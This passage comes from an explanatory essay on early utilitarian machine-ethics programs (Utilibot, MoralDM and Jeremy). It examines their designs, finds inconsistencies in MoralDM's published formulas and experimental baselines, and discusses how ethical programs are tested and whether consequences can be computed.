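Version 1.0 was far from hedonistic act utilitarianism. It scored physical health and ignored pleasure, so Ruth would score +1000 if she had perfect vital signs but was lonely and miserable. It also monitored only one user and never added together different people's welfare. In Gips's formula, Ruth has a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0, which amounts to egoism on her behalf. A visiting grandchild could slip on the wet floor without changing the score. The robot would call an ambulance if it estimated a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a stroke, because the score leaves out the crew's time and the next patient's needs. The designers could discourage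 false alarms with a negative reward for calling, but they would have to choose its size without any measure of the harm to other people.

Cloos planned to add Bentham's pleasure and pain only in version 2.0, using "experienced utility", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for how good or bad an experience feels from moment to moment. The user would complete a questionnaire, perhaps the RAND 36-item health survey. The survey fits Kahneman's idea poorly because most of its questions are about the past four weeks. Her answers might show that she had been in low spirits, but not whether she was enjoying a cup of tea at that moment. As with Jeremy, the user would report her own pleasure. Version 2.0 would also promote well-being more actively by suggesting exercise, reading e-books aloud and listening while the user talked through her feelings.

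Version 3.0 brings in a second person and treats well-being as something close to "happiness". Cloos argued that much of human happiness depends on other people, and he planned to add tools from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory could help the robot predict how two people will respond to each other, but it doesn't provide a way to add up their happiness, which a utilitarian robot would need when Ruth and a lodger wanted different things. The vital-sign scale, despite its faults, would have measured both people by the same physical standard, but no such standard exists for the kind of well-being Cloos planned to measure in version 3.0.

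### Was it ever built?

Apparently nobody built any version of Utilibot. Cloos described his paper as a sketch of a potential implementation, and he cited other researchers' work for most of the robot's physical abilities, such as handling objects and tracking people. Four years later, Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, cited the project as an example of the appeal of a utilitarian robot, but mentioned only Cloos's essay.

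Tolmeijer and colleagues included Utilibot among the 48 ethical machines in their survey, which accepted systems that existed only as reasonably detailed descriptions. They thought it seemed "a realistic thought experiment" whose features were plausible given earlier research. They recorded no evaluation, implementation details or code for it. It was the only one of the 48 that relied on probabilistic reasoning alone. They listed it as having a robot and automatic processing of sensor data, but these can only be features of the plan. The most similar system they describe is a 2017 home robot by Van Dang and colleagues, which scores each request from a family member against Asimov's laws and then obeys, refuses or proposes an alternative, though it uses a different software architecture.

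Cloos moved into academic philosophy. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists the Utilibot paper and his later work on knowledge, evidence and responsibility, but no further paper on robots. *Responsibility Beyond Belief* (Cloos 2018), his doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposes a new account of what people must know or believe to be morally responsible for what they do. His latest listed publication, from 2025, is an introduction to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

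## How did MoralDM combine counting lives with values that people refuse to trade?

MoralDM's designers, unlike those of Jeremy and Utilibot, set out to predict people's choices. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) starts from evidence that people often reject the option with the best total. The designers wanted MoralDM to reject it in the same cases, so they tested the program on published psychology experiments and counted an answer as correct if most participants had chosen it. The Andersons had instead wanted verdicts that matched those of expert ethicists.

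In their main example, a convoy of food trucks is heading for a refugee camp during a famine when you learn of a second camp with even more people. Redirecting the convoy there would save 1,000 people from death, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Under act utilitarianism, you should redirect the convoy. When the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested this scenario, 63 percent of participants chose not to redirect it, according to Dehghani's doctoral dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009).

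### Why people leave the convoy alone

A sacred value, also called a protected value, is one that people refuse to trade against other goods whatever the consequences. Human life is the usual example. Giving such a value infinite utility would not match how people behave, because someone who valued life infinitely would spend all their time and money on saving lives. Baron and his colleague Mark Spranca proposed instead that protected values come from rules about actions. A rule against causing deaths forbids diverting the convoy but allows leaving it alone, even though more people then die.

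If that is right, people with a protected value should object much more to harmful acts than to harmful omissions, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1999) found the expected correlation in three experiments in *Protected values and omission bias*. In a later review, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, they replicated it and argued that few people have protected values against omissions, because such values would require people to act and could create infinite obligations.

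Rules about actions should also make people less sensitive to quantity. To measure this, researchers might describe a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants give the largest number of downstream species they would sacrifice. Someone who would sacrifice up to 10 scores 10/20, or 0.5, and someone who would not sacrifice even one scores 0. Participants who then say that no benefit could justify causing the extinction of a fish species count as having a protected value.

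In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates the dam, the convoy and a similar choice about forests. Half the students answered the question above, and those with more protected values were less sensitive to quantity, with a correlation of −0.57. The other half decided whether they would open the dam if 2 species would be lost as a result, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. In that group the correlation was +0.38, so students with more protected values were more sensitive to quantity. Bartels and Medin suggest that a series of questions implies that some trade-off is acceptable, while the single question draws attention to whether one should act at all. The convoy showed no reliable difference in either format, partly because so many students had a protected value for human life.

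Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, found the opposite of omission bias. In their environmental scenarios, people with protected values preferred to act, and were more likely to feel a duty to act than a prohibition against acting. The omission bias that MoralDM's designers built in therefore appears with some questions but not others.

They also used a finding that people are more utilitarian when an intervention acts on the agent of harm than when it acts on a patient, meaning a potential victim. In one dilemma from Waldmann and Dieterich's *Throwing a Bomb on a Person* (2007), a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Some students read that the bomb could be thrown onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. Others read that one guest could be thrown onto the bomb. One person dies instead of nine in both versions, but the students tended to favour throwing the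 bomb (the agent) and to oppose throwing the guest (the patient). People were more utilitarian when the intervention acted on the agent in all four dilemmas.

Waldmann and Dieterich suggest that people compare what happens to the thing they act on with what would have happened to it otherwise. People who act on the bomb therefore compare nine deaths with one, while people who act on the guest compare the guest living with the guest dying and pay less attention to the other nine people. A second experiment counted against the idea that students simply objected to using people as a means. In one version, a diverted train would hit a bus carrying two people, and that bus was the only thing that could stop the train from reaching ten others. Students rated diverting the train at 4.74 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 4.85 when the two people were merely on the side track. Pushing the bus into the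 train's path scored only 3.73.

### From a story to a sum

Jeremy's users entered the numbers themselves, while MoralDM extracted them from a written story. The researchers first rewrote each dilemma in simplified English, because no program in 2008 could reliably understand unrestricted text. The rewritten convoy story states that 1,000 people in the second camp will die, that "you" can save them by ordering the convoy there, and that the order will cause 100 people to die in the first camp. A language program then translated the sentences into predicate calculus, a notation for formal logic, and a person chose the intended meaning when a sentence was ambiguous. The program inferred that the choice was between giving the order and doing nothing, and it inferred the consequences of each.

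The researchers could have written the logic by hand, but they worried about what they called "tailorability", the temptation to describe a case in whatever way makes the program succeed. A general-purpose translator reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since the researchers still wrote the simplified story and picked the meanings.

MoralDM also drew on 1.2 million facts (1.4 million by the time of the dissertation) from ResearchCyc, a large database of everyday knowledge. The researchers added a list of events that count as bad and a list of sacred values. For each option, the program found the affected groups, counted the people in each, treated deaths as negative and rescues as positive, and added the results.

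| Option | People saved | People who die | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the convoy | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Dehghani and colleagues don't show the calculation for doing nothing, but it gives −900 if the 100 people in the first camp count as saved. The totals for the two options are then equal in size and opposite in sign.

The MoralDM papers call these totals "expected utility", but the sums contain no probabilities because the program treats the outcomes stated in the stories as certain. If the convoy had an even chance of reaching the second camp, and the first camp lost its food either way, the expected utility of diverting it would be 0.5 × 900 − 0.5 × 1,100, or −100. Doing nothing would still be much worse. MoralDM's published method has no step for weighting outcomes by probability, although both Jeremy and Utilibot had one.

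### When are two numbers close?

To reproduce people's reduced sensitivity to quantity, MoralDM had to be able to treat very different totals as roughly the same. Its designers borrowed order-of-magnitude reasoning from engineering, where it allows people to compare quantities without exact figures. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, compares the method to a coarse balance, which registers a difference only if it is large enough. A coarser balance registers more pairs of weights as equal.

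MoralDM's measure of coarseness is a number called $k$, between 0 and 1. Two quantities $A$ and $B$ are "close to" each other if

$$|A-B|\le k\cdot\max(|A|,|B|)$$

and "distant from" each other if the difference is larger than that. There is also a middle relation, in which one quantity is merely greater than the other, and it can overlap with both. The numbers 100 and 1,000 differ by 900, so they are close only if $k$ is at least 0.9. For 900 and 1,000, a $k$ of 0.1 is enough.

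The program sets $k$ in two steps. It starts from the two utilities $a$ and $b$:

$$k=1-\frac{|a|}{|b|}$$

MoralDM then adjusts $k$ by an amount $\varepsilon$, which is $k/(1-k)$ when $k$ is below ½ and $(1-k)/k$ otherwise. It adds $\varepsilon$ if a sacred value is involved, which makes the comparison coarser, and subtracts $\varepsilon$ if none is. It can also adjust $k$ based on the causal structure of the story, such as whether the intervention acts on the agent or the patient.

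In the convoy case as published, the utilities are 900 and −900, so $k$ starts at 0. Dehghani and colleagues give $\varepsilon$ as 1. They judge that the causal structure makes no difference between the two options, and causing someone's death violates a sacred value, so $k$ becomes 1. The program then classifies 900 and −900 as "close to" each other. Without the sacred value, $k$ would have stayed at 0 and the program would have classified them as "distant".

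### Rules and earlier cases

Two parts of the program then work on the decision at the same time. One applies three rules:

- If no sacred value is involved, choose the option with the highest utility.
- If a sacred value is involved and the utilities are not an order of magnitude apart, choose the option that does not violate the sacred value.
- If a sacred value is involved but the utilities are an order of magnitude apart, choose the option with the highest utility.

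Only the middle rule can make MoralDM choose an option with a lower utilitarian total. It applies in the convoy case, so MoralDM chooses to do nothing, as most participants did.

However, doing nothing doesn't respect the sacred value either, since 1,000 people die. The program avoids this problem because, in the dissertation's code, the rule requires a sacred value to be involved and then selects the option labelled as inaction. In effect, the program chooses inaction when sacred values conflict. In a solved case about moving government money from a factory with 50 workers to one with 500, the stored explanation records that both options involve a sacred value, and the program still picks inaction.

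The other part of the program reasons by analogy. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, software based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people compare situations by matching relations more than surface details. The engine lines up the new story with every solved case in memory and scores the similarity. If the score passes a threshold and the options' utilities are related in the same way in both cases ("close to", for example), the program applies the old decision to the new case. It chooses the option supported by the most matching cases and breaks ties by average similarity.

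MoralDM can use the factory case as an analogy for the convoy case. The transfer of money corresponds to the order to the trucks, and the lost jobs correspond to the deaths in the first camp, so "leave the money where it is" becomes "leave the convoy alone". The match is not strong. Its similarity score is 0.474, just above the dissertation's threshold of 0.45.

When the rules and the analogies agree, MoralDM reports their common answer. If only one of them produces an answer, the program uses it, and if neither does, it makes no decision. If they disagree, the 2008 program follows the rules, but Dehghani's dissertation changed this so that a very similar earlier case overrides the rules. The designers tested this approach in three experiments. They thought analogy would cover cases their rules had missed, and a 2015 extension developed the analogical part further.

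Dehghani's dissertation also adds a rule that checks whether an option involves a sacrifice that the culture considers moral and, if so, picks the option with the highest utility. He added it after presenting the convoy and three other dilemmas to 270 people in Iran. Two-thirds of them considered human life sacred, but 79 percent of that group chose to divert the convoy. Many explained that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. Dehghani did not regard this as utilitarian reasoning, because they were sacrificing a sacred value to protect the same value elsewhere. For the convoy, the rule gives the same answer as Bentham's utilitarianism.

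### Checking the arithmetic

The published calculation for the convoy does not follow from the published formulas. When $k = 0$, the formula for $\varepsilon$ gives 0/(1 − 0) = 0 rather than 1, which it gives only when $k = ½$. Adding $\varepsilon$ therefore leaves $k$ at 0, whether or not a sacred value is involved.

Even if $k$ were 1, the two utilities would not count as close. They differ by 1,800, and $k=1$ allows a difference of at most 900. The same problem affects any pair with opposite signs, because a positive and a negative number are always further apart than either is from zero. If the program had followed the printed formulas, it would have classed the utilities as "distant", applied the third rule, and sent the convoy to the second camp.

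This doesn't seem to be a misprint in a single paper, since the order-of-magnitude paper and the dissertation a year later have the same figures. *MoralDM*, which Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues wrote with the psychologist Rumen Iliev, leaves out the details of how $k$ is computed. Its example is a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year in one area and could save 200 in another. The paper gives the utilities as 150 and −150 and calls them "almost equal", which is impossible for the same reason.

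The code printed in the dissertation points to a likely explanation. For the option of diverting the convoy, it compares the 100 deaths, entered as −100, with the 1,000 rescues, rather than comparing the totals for the two options. Then $k$ starts at 1 − 100/1,000, or 0.9, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The sacred value raises $k$ to about 1.01, slightly above its supposed maximum. If the program ignores the minus sign, the difference is 900, which is below the limit of about 1,011, so the numbers are close and MoralDM does nothing, as published. Keeping the sign would make the difference 1,100 and the numbers distant. The program probably ignored the sign, and the papers probably described the calculation wrongly.

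But this version has a problem of its own. Call the smaller number $a$ and the larger $b$. The starting value of $k$ is $1-a/b$, so the limit for being close is

$$k\cdot b=b-a$$

which is exactly the difference between the two numbers. Every pair therefore starts on the border between "close" and "distant", whatever its size, and the adjustment for sacred values tips it one way or the other. Suppose that one death would save a million people. The program would start with $k=0.999999$, add a tiny $\varepsilon$ and class the numbers as close, just as it did with 100 and 1,000. It would then do nothing.

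So if the program worked this way, the number of lives had no influence on whether it applied a sacred value. The third rule, which was meant to let very large stakes override sacred values, would apply only if the causal structure subtracted more from $k$ than the sacred value added. Baron and Spranca claimed only that protected values make people less sensitive to quantity, and the dam question measures how much less, on a scale from 0 to 1. This version of MoralDM could not represent a person who would let 100 die to save 1,000 but not to save 150.

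### Agents, patients and a reversed rule

The papers also contradict one another about interventions on the agent of harm, such as the bomb. Waldmann and Dieterich found that people are more utilitarian when they act on the agent, so the program should be more sensitive to quantity in those cases. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* reports this finding correctly, but a few pages later cites it as the reason for applying low sensitivity to those same cases. The other two papers in the group misreport the finding and also reverse the rule.

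In the dissertation, MoralDM now correctly adds $\varepsilon$ for an intervention on the patient and subtracts it for one on the agent. A comment on the code attributes this rule to Waldmann and Dieterich, but the background chapter still reverses their result. The papers also treat direct and indirect harm inconsistently. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* makes the program more sensitive to quantity when the harm is indirect. The other two 2008 papers make it less sensitive in that case, even though both report that people are less sensitive when they cause harm directly.

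Even with the rule corrected, the formulas as printed don't reproduce the finding. When the bomb could go onto the patio, one death is set against nine, so $k$ starts at 8/9. The sacred value adds $\varepsilon$ and the intervention on the agent subtracts it. That leaves $k$ on the border, where the definition still counts the numbers as close. The program would therefore leave the bomb where it is, whereas the students leaned towards throwing it.

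### How much of MoralDM is utilitarian?

The first rule is utilitarian in form, since it picks the highest total and counts everyone equally. But it adds up lives saved, not pleasure or any other form of well-being. Each life saved scores 1, whatever the person's age or health, and the calculation leaves out how the survivors feel. A hedonistic act utilitarian would also consider how long the people in each camp were likely to live after the famine.

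MoralDM also counts different things in different stories: workers who lose their jobs in the factory case and species of fish in the dam case. Each scores 1, as a human life does, whereas Jeremy used a crude scale of pleasure with five levels. MoralDM's scoring works when both sides of a dilemma involve the same kind of loss, as in the convoy, factory and dam cases. But if a story set the jobs of 50 people against the lives of 10, the method as described would give the jobs five times the weight.

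The utilitarian rule would also seldom have applied. The dissertation lists six kinds of event as bad: dying, deforestation, extinction, starvation, being laid off and being harmed. All six are also in its list of sacred values, where they are tied to particular groups, such as factory workers for layoffs and homeless people for harm. So when the program recognised a bad event in a story, it would usually have recognised a sacred value too. Several of the sacred values closely match the test dilemmas, including one that protects nature reserves from the army.

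That would be a serious fault in a program for finding the right action. But MoralDM modelled people's choices, so its list of sacred values only had to fit the people it modelled. Dehghani presented this as an advantage, since a researcher could enter the values of a different culture. By his figures, most of his Iranian participants did not consider fish species, forests or factory jobs sacred, so their list would have been much shorter.

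Prediction is not always easy to separate from advice. Dehghani writes in the dissertation that robots are entering medicine and the military, and that "it is important that they can make morally correct judgments". MoralDM's standard of correctness is what most participants in an experiment chose. If a relief agency used MoralDM as an ethical advisor, the program would recommend leaving the convoy on its route and letting 1,000 people die, because 63 percent of participants chose that. In Iran, with the added rule, it would recommend the opposite.

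## How were the programs tested, and what did the tests show?

A program that picks an action can succeed by calculating correctly, by agreeing with expert ethicists, or by agreeing with most people. These standards can conflict, as in a case from Anderson and colleagues in which killing one unimportant person would save five important ones. If a user of Jeremy rated every survival as very pleasurable, every death as very displeasurable, and all of them as very likely, the killing would score 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4 and leaving things alone would score −6.4. Jeremy would correctly calculate that the killing scores higher and recommend it, but most ethicists would reject that recommendation. Ordinary people's answers vary with how the killing happens, as in the restaurant bomb dilemma, and Jeremy has no input for this.

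Jeremy's designers mainly cared whether it added up pleasure and displeasure correctly, while MoralDM's mainly cared whether its choices matched those of most people. Cloos proposed to check whether Utilibot noticed danger and responded to it, but he set no standard for its moral verdicts. Apparently, no panel of ethicists evaluated any of the three programs, even though the Andersons had made agreement with ethicists a requirement. They applied that requirement to the theory behind Jeremy by argument, and then used ethicists' verdicts to build their next program, the medical advisor MedEthEx.

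### The trial that Jeremy never had

The Andersons and Armen apparently published no trial of Jeremy. Their 2006 article describes the input screen, gives the numbers behind it, and then turns to the objection that the theory can violate people's rights. Anderson and Anderson later wrote that this early work had established that a program can compute the ethically correct action using a well-known theory. "Correct" here can only mean correct according to the theory, so writing the program and checking a few totals by hand was enough to support that claim.

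The Andersons and Armen also claimed that machines can follow Bentham's theory at least as well as people, given the same data. They argued for this claim but did not test it. An experimenter could have done so by giving the same facts to Jeremy and to volunteers trying to follow the theory, then counting the volunteers' arithmetic errors and the times they favoured their friends.

An even easier trial would have been to ask ten people to enter the same dilemma and check whether Jeremy gave them all the same answer. The experimenters would not have needed to know the right answer. Changing one estimate by one level reversed the choice between the sea and the den, so ten sensible users might well have received different recommendations.

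### Utilibot's proposed trials

Cloos wanted to train and test Utilibot 1.0, with one user living alongside it, in a laboratory home such as MIT's PlaceLab, where sensors and software already monitored the rooms and the occupant. To test the User Network, the experimenters would feed the robot an ECG typical of a stroke while the user acted out the symptoms. To test the Environment Network, they would bring new products or hazards into the house. The robot would have to recognise each one as a possible danger, link it to the harm it could cause, and update its map of the house. When it made tea, it would have to check that no gas was leaking and that no burner was still on.

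Simulating the stroke was sensible, because at the rate assumed for Ruth, one stroke in 200,000 hours, the experimenters would wait about 23 years for a real one. But if every trial is a stroke, a robot that calls an ambulance at any odd reading will pass them all. The experimenters would also need to leave the robot with a healthy user for months and count its false alarms. Under the same invented figures, the suspicious ECG pattern would appear about nine times in a year of ordinary life.

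The mopping routine would be easier to judge, because a test could count Ruth's walks across a wet floor instead of falls, which are too rare to count. With the figures used earlier, she would walk across a wet floor about 12 times a month if the robot mopped every day without waiting, and less than once a month if it waited for her nap.

All of these trials have an obvious right answer: phone for help, turn off the stove, keep people off the wet floor. None would make the robot choose between two harms, which is when the values on Cloos's scale from −1000 to +1000 matter most. A Utilibot could pass every trial and still give Ruth the fever medicine that kills one patient in five. Cloos reported no results from these proposed trials, and nobody seems to have built the robot.

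### Eight out of eight

MoralDM is the only one of the three programs with published experiments. In the first, Dehghani and colleagues gave it eight dilemmas from studies by Ritov and Baron and by Waldmann and Dieterich. It chose the same answer as most participants in all eight. After each correct decision, the program stored the case for later use.

The rules alone also got all eight dilemmas right, while analogy alone got five. Analogy failed on the first dilemma because the memory was still empty, and on two others because their causal structure differed too much from anything stored. In one of those two, according to Dehghani, a torpedo will kill six soldiers unless someone destroys it, but destroying it will kill three soldiers elsewhere.

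Dehghani and colleagues report that the result is statistically significant, with *p* below 0.005. Choosing by coin toss would match the majority in all eight dilemmas with probability 1/256, or about 0.004, so they presumably compared MoralDM with guessing. They also write that people chose the option with the lower total utility in all eight dilemmas. A utilitarian program would therefore have scored zero, and a program that worked out the utilitarian answer and then chose the opposite would have scored eight, which makes it a much stronger baseline than guessing. In dilemmas like the convoy, where acting saves more people, a program that answered "do nothing" without reading the story would have done just as well.

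The eight dilemmas therefore could not show that MoralDM counted lives in the right cases and not in others, which was the point of combining the two approaches. All of them involved sacred values, so they did not test the rule for cases without one. The rule that lets very large stakes override a sacred value picks the higher total, which was never the right answer in these dilemmas. They tested only the rule that favours inaction. If the program ignored the number of lives whenever a sacred value was present, as the printed code suggests, its score would have been the same. A dilemma that set one death against a million could have exposed this fault.

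The claim about all eight dilemmas may be slightly too strong. Destroying the torpedo means acting on the agent of harm, and Waldmann and Dieterich found people more willing to intervene in such cases. If most of their students favoured destroying it, a program that always chose the lower total would have scored only seven, and the torpedo would be the only dilemma in which MoralDM had to intervene. Neither the paper nor the dissertation lists the majority's choice for each dilemma, so it is hard to tell.

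The designers also drew on the same two studies when they wrote the rules. That is normal when testing whether a theory can be turned into a working program, but it leaves open how well the program predicts answers its designers haven't seen. The analogical part had a more direct advantage, because Dehghani set its threshold for an acceptable match using four scenarios picked at random from the test set. Dehghani tried values from 0.35 to 0.6 and kept the best, 0.45. At 0.5, the program would have rejected the match between the convoy and the factory, which scored 0.474.

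### Twelve more dilemmas, most of them encoded by hand

The second experiment used twelve dilemmas from Ritov and Baron to test whether analogy could fill gaps in the rules, and found that it could. The rules and analogy were both right in eight cases, analogy alone was right in three, and both failed in one. In a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for example, MoralDM had no rule stating that the land was sacred to Israelis, so the rules gave no answer. Dehghani and colleagues say that analogy solved such cases by matching them with others, such as one about saving a nature reserve.

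Dehghani adds in the dissertation that a cost-benefit calculation fails to predict the majority's answer in these dilemmas too. The simple alternative is therefore viable in both experiments.

| Method | First experiment (8 dilemmas) | Second experiment (12 dilemmas) |
|---|---|---|
| MoralDM | 8 | 11 |
| Rules alone | 8 | 8 |
| Analogy alone | 5 | 11 |
| Always choose the lower total | 8 | 12 |

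The rival beats MoralDM by one. It also weakens the case for analogy, because if nearly every solved case in the memory ends in "do nothing", almost any successful match will recommend doing nothing, however good or bad the likeness between the stories. The settlements and the nature reserve may be alike in a morally relevant way, but this experiment can't show that MoralDM detected that likeness.

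The language program could not translate eight of the twelve dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand. This brought back the risk of tailoring the inputs to the model, which automatic translation was meant to reduce. The other four are probably the Ritov and Baron dilemmas from the first experiment, which the language program had already handled. If so, only the eight hand-encoded dilemmas were new, and on those MoralDM got seven right and the rules got four, both lower proportions than in the table.

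Analogy's score of 11 seems to conflict with Dehghani's statement that analogy always fails on the first case of an experiment, because the memory is empty, and that the rules then solve it. In the second experiment, the rules solved no case that analogy failed to solve. The memory may have carried over from the first experiment, in which case analogy could have matched some dilemmas with stored copies of themselves.

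### Learning from a larger memory

The third experiment tested whether the program improves with experience, which the earlier experiments had not. Dehghani and colleagues built a case library from every combination of one to seven of the eight dilemmas solved in the first experiment, 254 libraries in all. For each library, they had the analogical part solve the dilemmas that were missing from it.

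MoralDM answered more dilemmas correctly as its case libraries grew, with a correlation of 0.97 between library size and correct answers. The share of dilemmas it left unanswered fell almost as steadily. Wrong answers rose from 18 percent to 25 percent, a change that Dehghani and colleagues call insignificant.

These percentages rest on much less evidence than the 254 libraries suggest, because all 1,016 decisions are about the same eight dilemmas. With seven cases in memory, there are only eight decisions, one for each dilemma left out, so the 25 percent is two wrong answers. Those errors may well be on the two dilemmas with unusual causal structures where analogy had failed in the first experiment. The correlations use only seven points, one for each library size, so a real rise in errors could easily fail to reach significance.

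As its library grew, the program answered more dilemmas, and most of the additional answers were right. However, it did not get better at rejecting misleading matches. With a full library, analogy gave the wrong answer to a quarter of the dilemmas. The rule "always choose the lower total" would have got all of them right, or all but the torpedo.

### Whose majority?

In the experiments, MoralDM's decision counts as correct if it matches the majority's choice, however small the majority. In the convoy case, its answer counts as correct even though more than a third of participants rejected it. Predicting the percentage who chose each option would be a harder test. So would predicting which people would divert the convoy, since according to the theory behind MoralDM, that choice is linked to a person's own sacred values.

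Dehghani's work in Iran came closer to a test of this kind, and MoralDM matched the majority there in all four dilemmas. On his reading, most of the Iranians favoured the higher total every time, so a plain utilitarian program would also have matched them. However, MoralDM matched both the Iranians and the participants in the original studies, which no program with one fixed preference could do.

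The four matches are due mostly to Dehghani, who could set the list of sacred values and added the rule about sacrifice only after seeing the answers. They show that MoralDM can represent the Iranian answers once a researcher knows them. He would have needed new dilemmas and participants to show that it can predict them.

Dehghani ran one more set of simulations, using Iranian stories of self-sacrifice. In one, which Iranian children read in their third-grade schoolbook, a farmer sees that a landslide has blocked a railway line. He sets fire to his coat and stands in front of an oncoming train to warn the driver. Dehghani wrote variants that changed the surface details (a collapsed bridge and a bus), the moral structure (the man would become famous and might win a cash prize), or both. He asked Iranians and Americans whether the man should risk his life.

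| Variant | Iranians who chose the risk | Americans who chose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| New surface details | 83% | 46% |
| New moral structure | 56% | 37% |
| Both | 47% | 48% |

With the original stories in its memory, MoralDM chose self-sacrifice when only a story's surface details had changed, and otherwise chose whatever benefited the man himself. Without the stories, it always chose what benefited him, which matched the American majority. Dehghani concluded that the program had distinguished the variants as the Iranians did. It reproduced the main difference, but one of its answers was wrong by the standard of the earlier experiments, because 56 percent of the Iranians still chose the risk when only the moral structure changed, and MoralDM did not.

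These simulations also use "utilitarian" in an unusual sense. Dehghani calls the option that is best for the man in the story utilitarian, and MoralDM picks it by adding up his benefits alone. Under act utilitarianism, the passengers on the train would count too, and risking one life to save many could easily have the higher total.

### Why is there no agreed test?

MoralDM's designers had answers to compare with their program's, but many designers of ethical programs have had nothing comparable. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no generally accepted test cases and no consensus on how to validate such programs. Of the ten implementations he compared, only three had evaluations with human users. Five had simulations, including two that also had user evaluations, and four had neither.

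Researchers usually test programs on dilemmas instead. Nallur lists four common ones, including the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between a track with five workers and a track with one, and a case about whether a healthcare robot may lie to get a patient to exercise. He acknowledges the objections that such dilemmas cover few areas of life and may reflect the biases of the technologists who pick them, but expects engineers to keep using them until someone offers another objective test. MoralDM's experiments suggest that a set of dilemmas needs to include some where people accept the trade and some where they refuse it, because otherwise a program that always gives the same answer can pass.

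Engineers can rigorously check that a program follows its own rule by using a model checker, software that tests whether a property holds in every state a system can reach. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Dennis and colleagues rebuilt a "consequence engine", a component that simulates the results of a robot's possible actions and selects the most ethical one, so that they could verify it this way. The method is slow, and Nallur reports that checking four properties of an autonomous aircraft took four days. It also doesn't test whether the rule is good, so a model checker could prove that Jeremy always recommends the action with the highest total even when that action involves killing.

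To test the rule itself, the Andersons advocated an "ethical Turing test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could be mistaken for a person's. As *A Fuzzy Approach* describes it, testers compare the machine's preferred action in a dilemma with an ethicist's choice, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match. The test measures the agreement that Jeremy's designers wanted from a theory, but it works only where ethicists agree with one another. The testers also have to decide which ethicists to ask and how many matches are enough.

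*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) lists three unsettled problems in evaluating artificial moral agents: who is entitled to judge, which criteria are suitable, and how to build tools that reveal an agent's reasoning. MoralDM shows why the reasoning matters, since its first score would be the same whether it weighed 100 lives against 1,000 or ignored the numbers. Its designers could at least read its rules and arithmetic.

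Most evaluations of today's AI models still use MoralDM's standard. According to *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark for moral decisions, they typically test whether a model's choices in written scenarios match human moral standards. The paper also cites a finding by Cheung and colleagues that large language models reproduce and amplify human cognitive biases in moral decisions. MoralDM's designers deliberately built in one such bias, omission bias, and counted the answers that showed it as successes in their experiments. An evaluator looking for the action that saves the most lives would have marked the same answers wrong.

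## Could a machine obtain and compute the consequences that the theory needs?

The convoy story states how many people will die in each camp, and MoralDM treated those figures as certain. Outside a story, an agent has to work out the consequences of its actions itself. Critics doubted that any machine could do this for a theory that counts every effect on everyone.

Cloos discussed two of their objections. One was that act utilitarianism tells an agent to do what will actually have the best results, which only an omniscient agent could know in advance. The other, which he paraphrased from a 2000 article by Allen, Varner and Zinser, was that the calculation is intractable, meaning it would take an unrealistic amount of time or memory. No machine could trace all the consequences of all its possible actions, for everyone affected, for all time, and still act promptly. Gips had raised a third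 difficulty, that nobody knew how to compare one person's pleasure with another's. Cloos postponed it by giving his first robot only one person to look after.

Allen and colleagues remarked that philosophers had seldom asked whether anyone could apply their theories mechanically. Wallach (2007), one of those colleagues, argued that rule-based theories faced difficulties too. Any machine that applies a moral theory needs to know how people behave, what its own actions will do, and whether it has enough information to decide. It also needs a way to limit how much it considers. He called these versions of the "frame problem", an old problem in artificial intelligence of how a system can ignore what is irrelevant without first examining it.

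### A standard for acts and a method for choosing them

Cloos replied that both objections mistake utilitarianism for a decision procedure. He wrote that most utilitarians use the principle of utility as a criterion of rightness and do not require anyone to establish beforehand that an act will meet it. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) agrees that Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered the principle as a standard rather than a strict method, and cites a 1971 article by Bales on the distinction.

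Cloos used expected utility to guide choices, much as a driver uses traffic reports to choose a route. A choice made this way can be sensible and still turn out to be wrong, as when a driver follows the reports and gets stuck behind an accident.

This is a good answer to the demand for omniscience, but it does little about intractability, because expected utility requires more calculation. An omniscient agent would have to examine one future for each action, while an agent unsure about ten independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ruth will nap, has to examine 1,024. Cloos more or less conceded the point later in his paper, when he wrote that his Decision Network carried out the main part of the utilitarian procedure, "barring the stipulation" that an agent could account for the effects of every action on everyone. So his robot would leave out some effects, and the criterion doesn't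 specify which ones an agent may safely ignore.

### What the robot leaves out

Utilibot 2.0 would have suggested exercise. Suppose Ruth's hip is stiff and a course of exercises would make it sore for 30 days, which counts as −1 point a day. After that, she has an 80 percent chance of walking more easily, which is worth 0.5 points a day, for an expected value of 0.4 points a day. Her daughter would have to move in to help for the first month and would lose 1.2 points a day. Doing nothing scores 0.

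| What the robot counts | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, for three months | −30 + 60 × 0.4 | −6 |
| Ruth, for six months | −30 + 150 × 0.4 | 30 |
| Ruth and her daughter, for six months | −30 − 36 + 150 × 0.4 | −6 |
| The same, with easier walking worth 0.7 a day | −30 − 36 + 150 × 0.56 | 18 |

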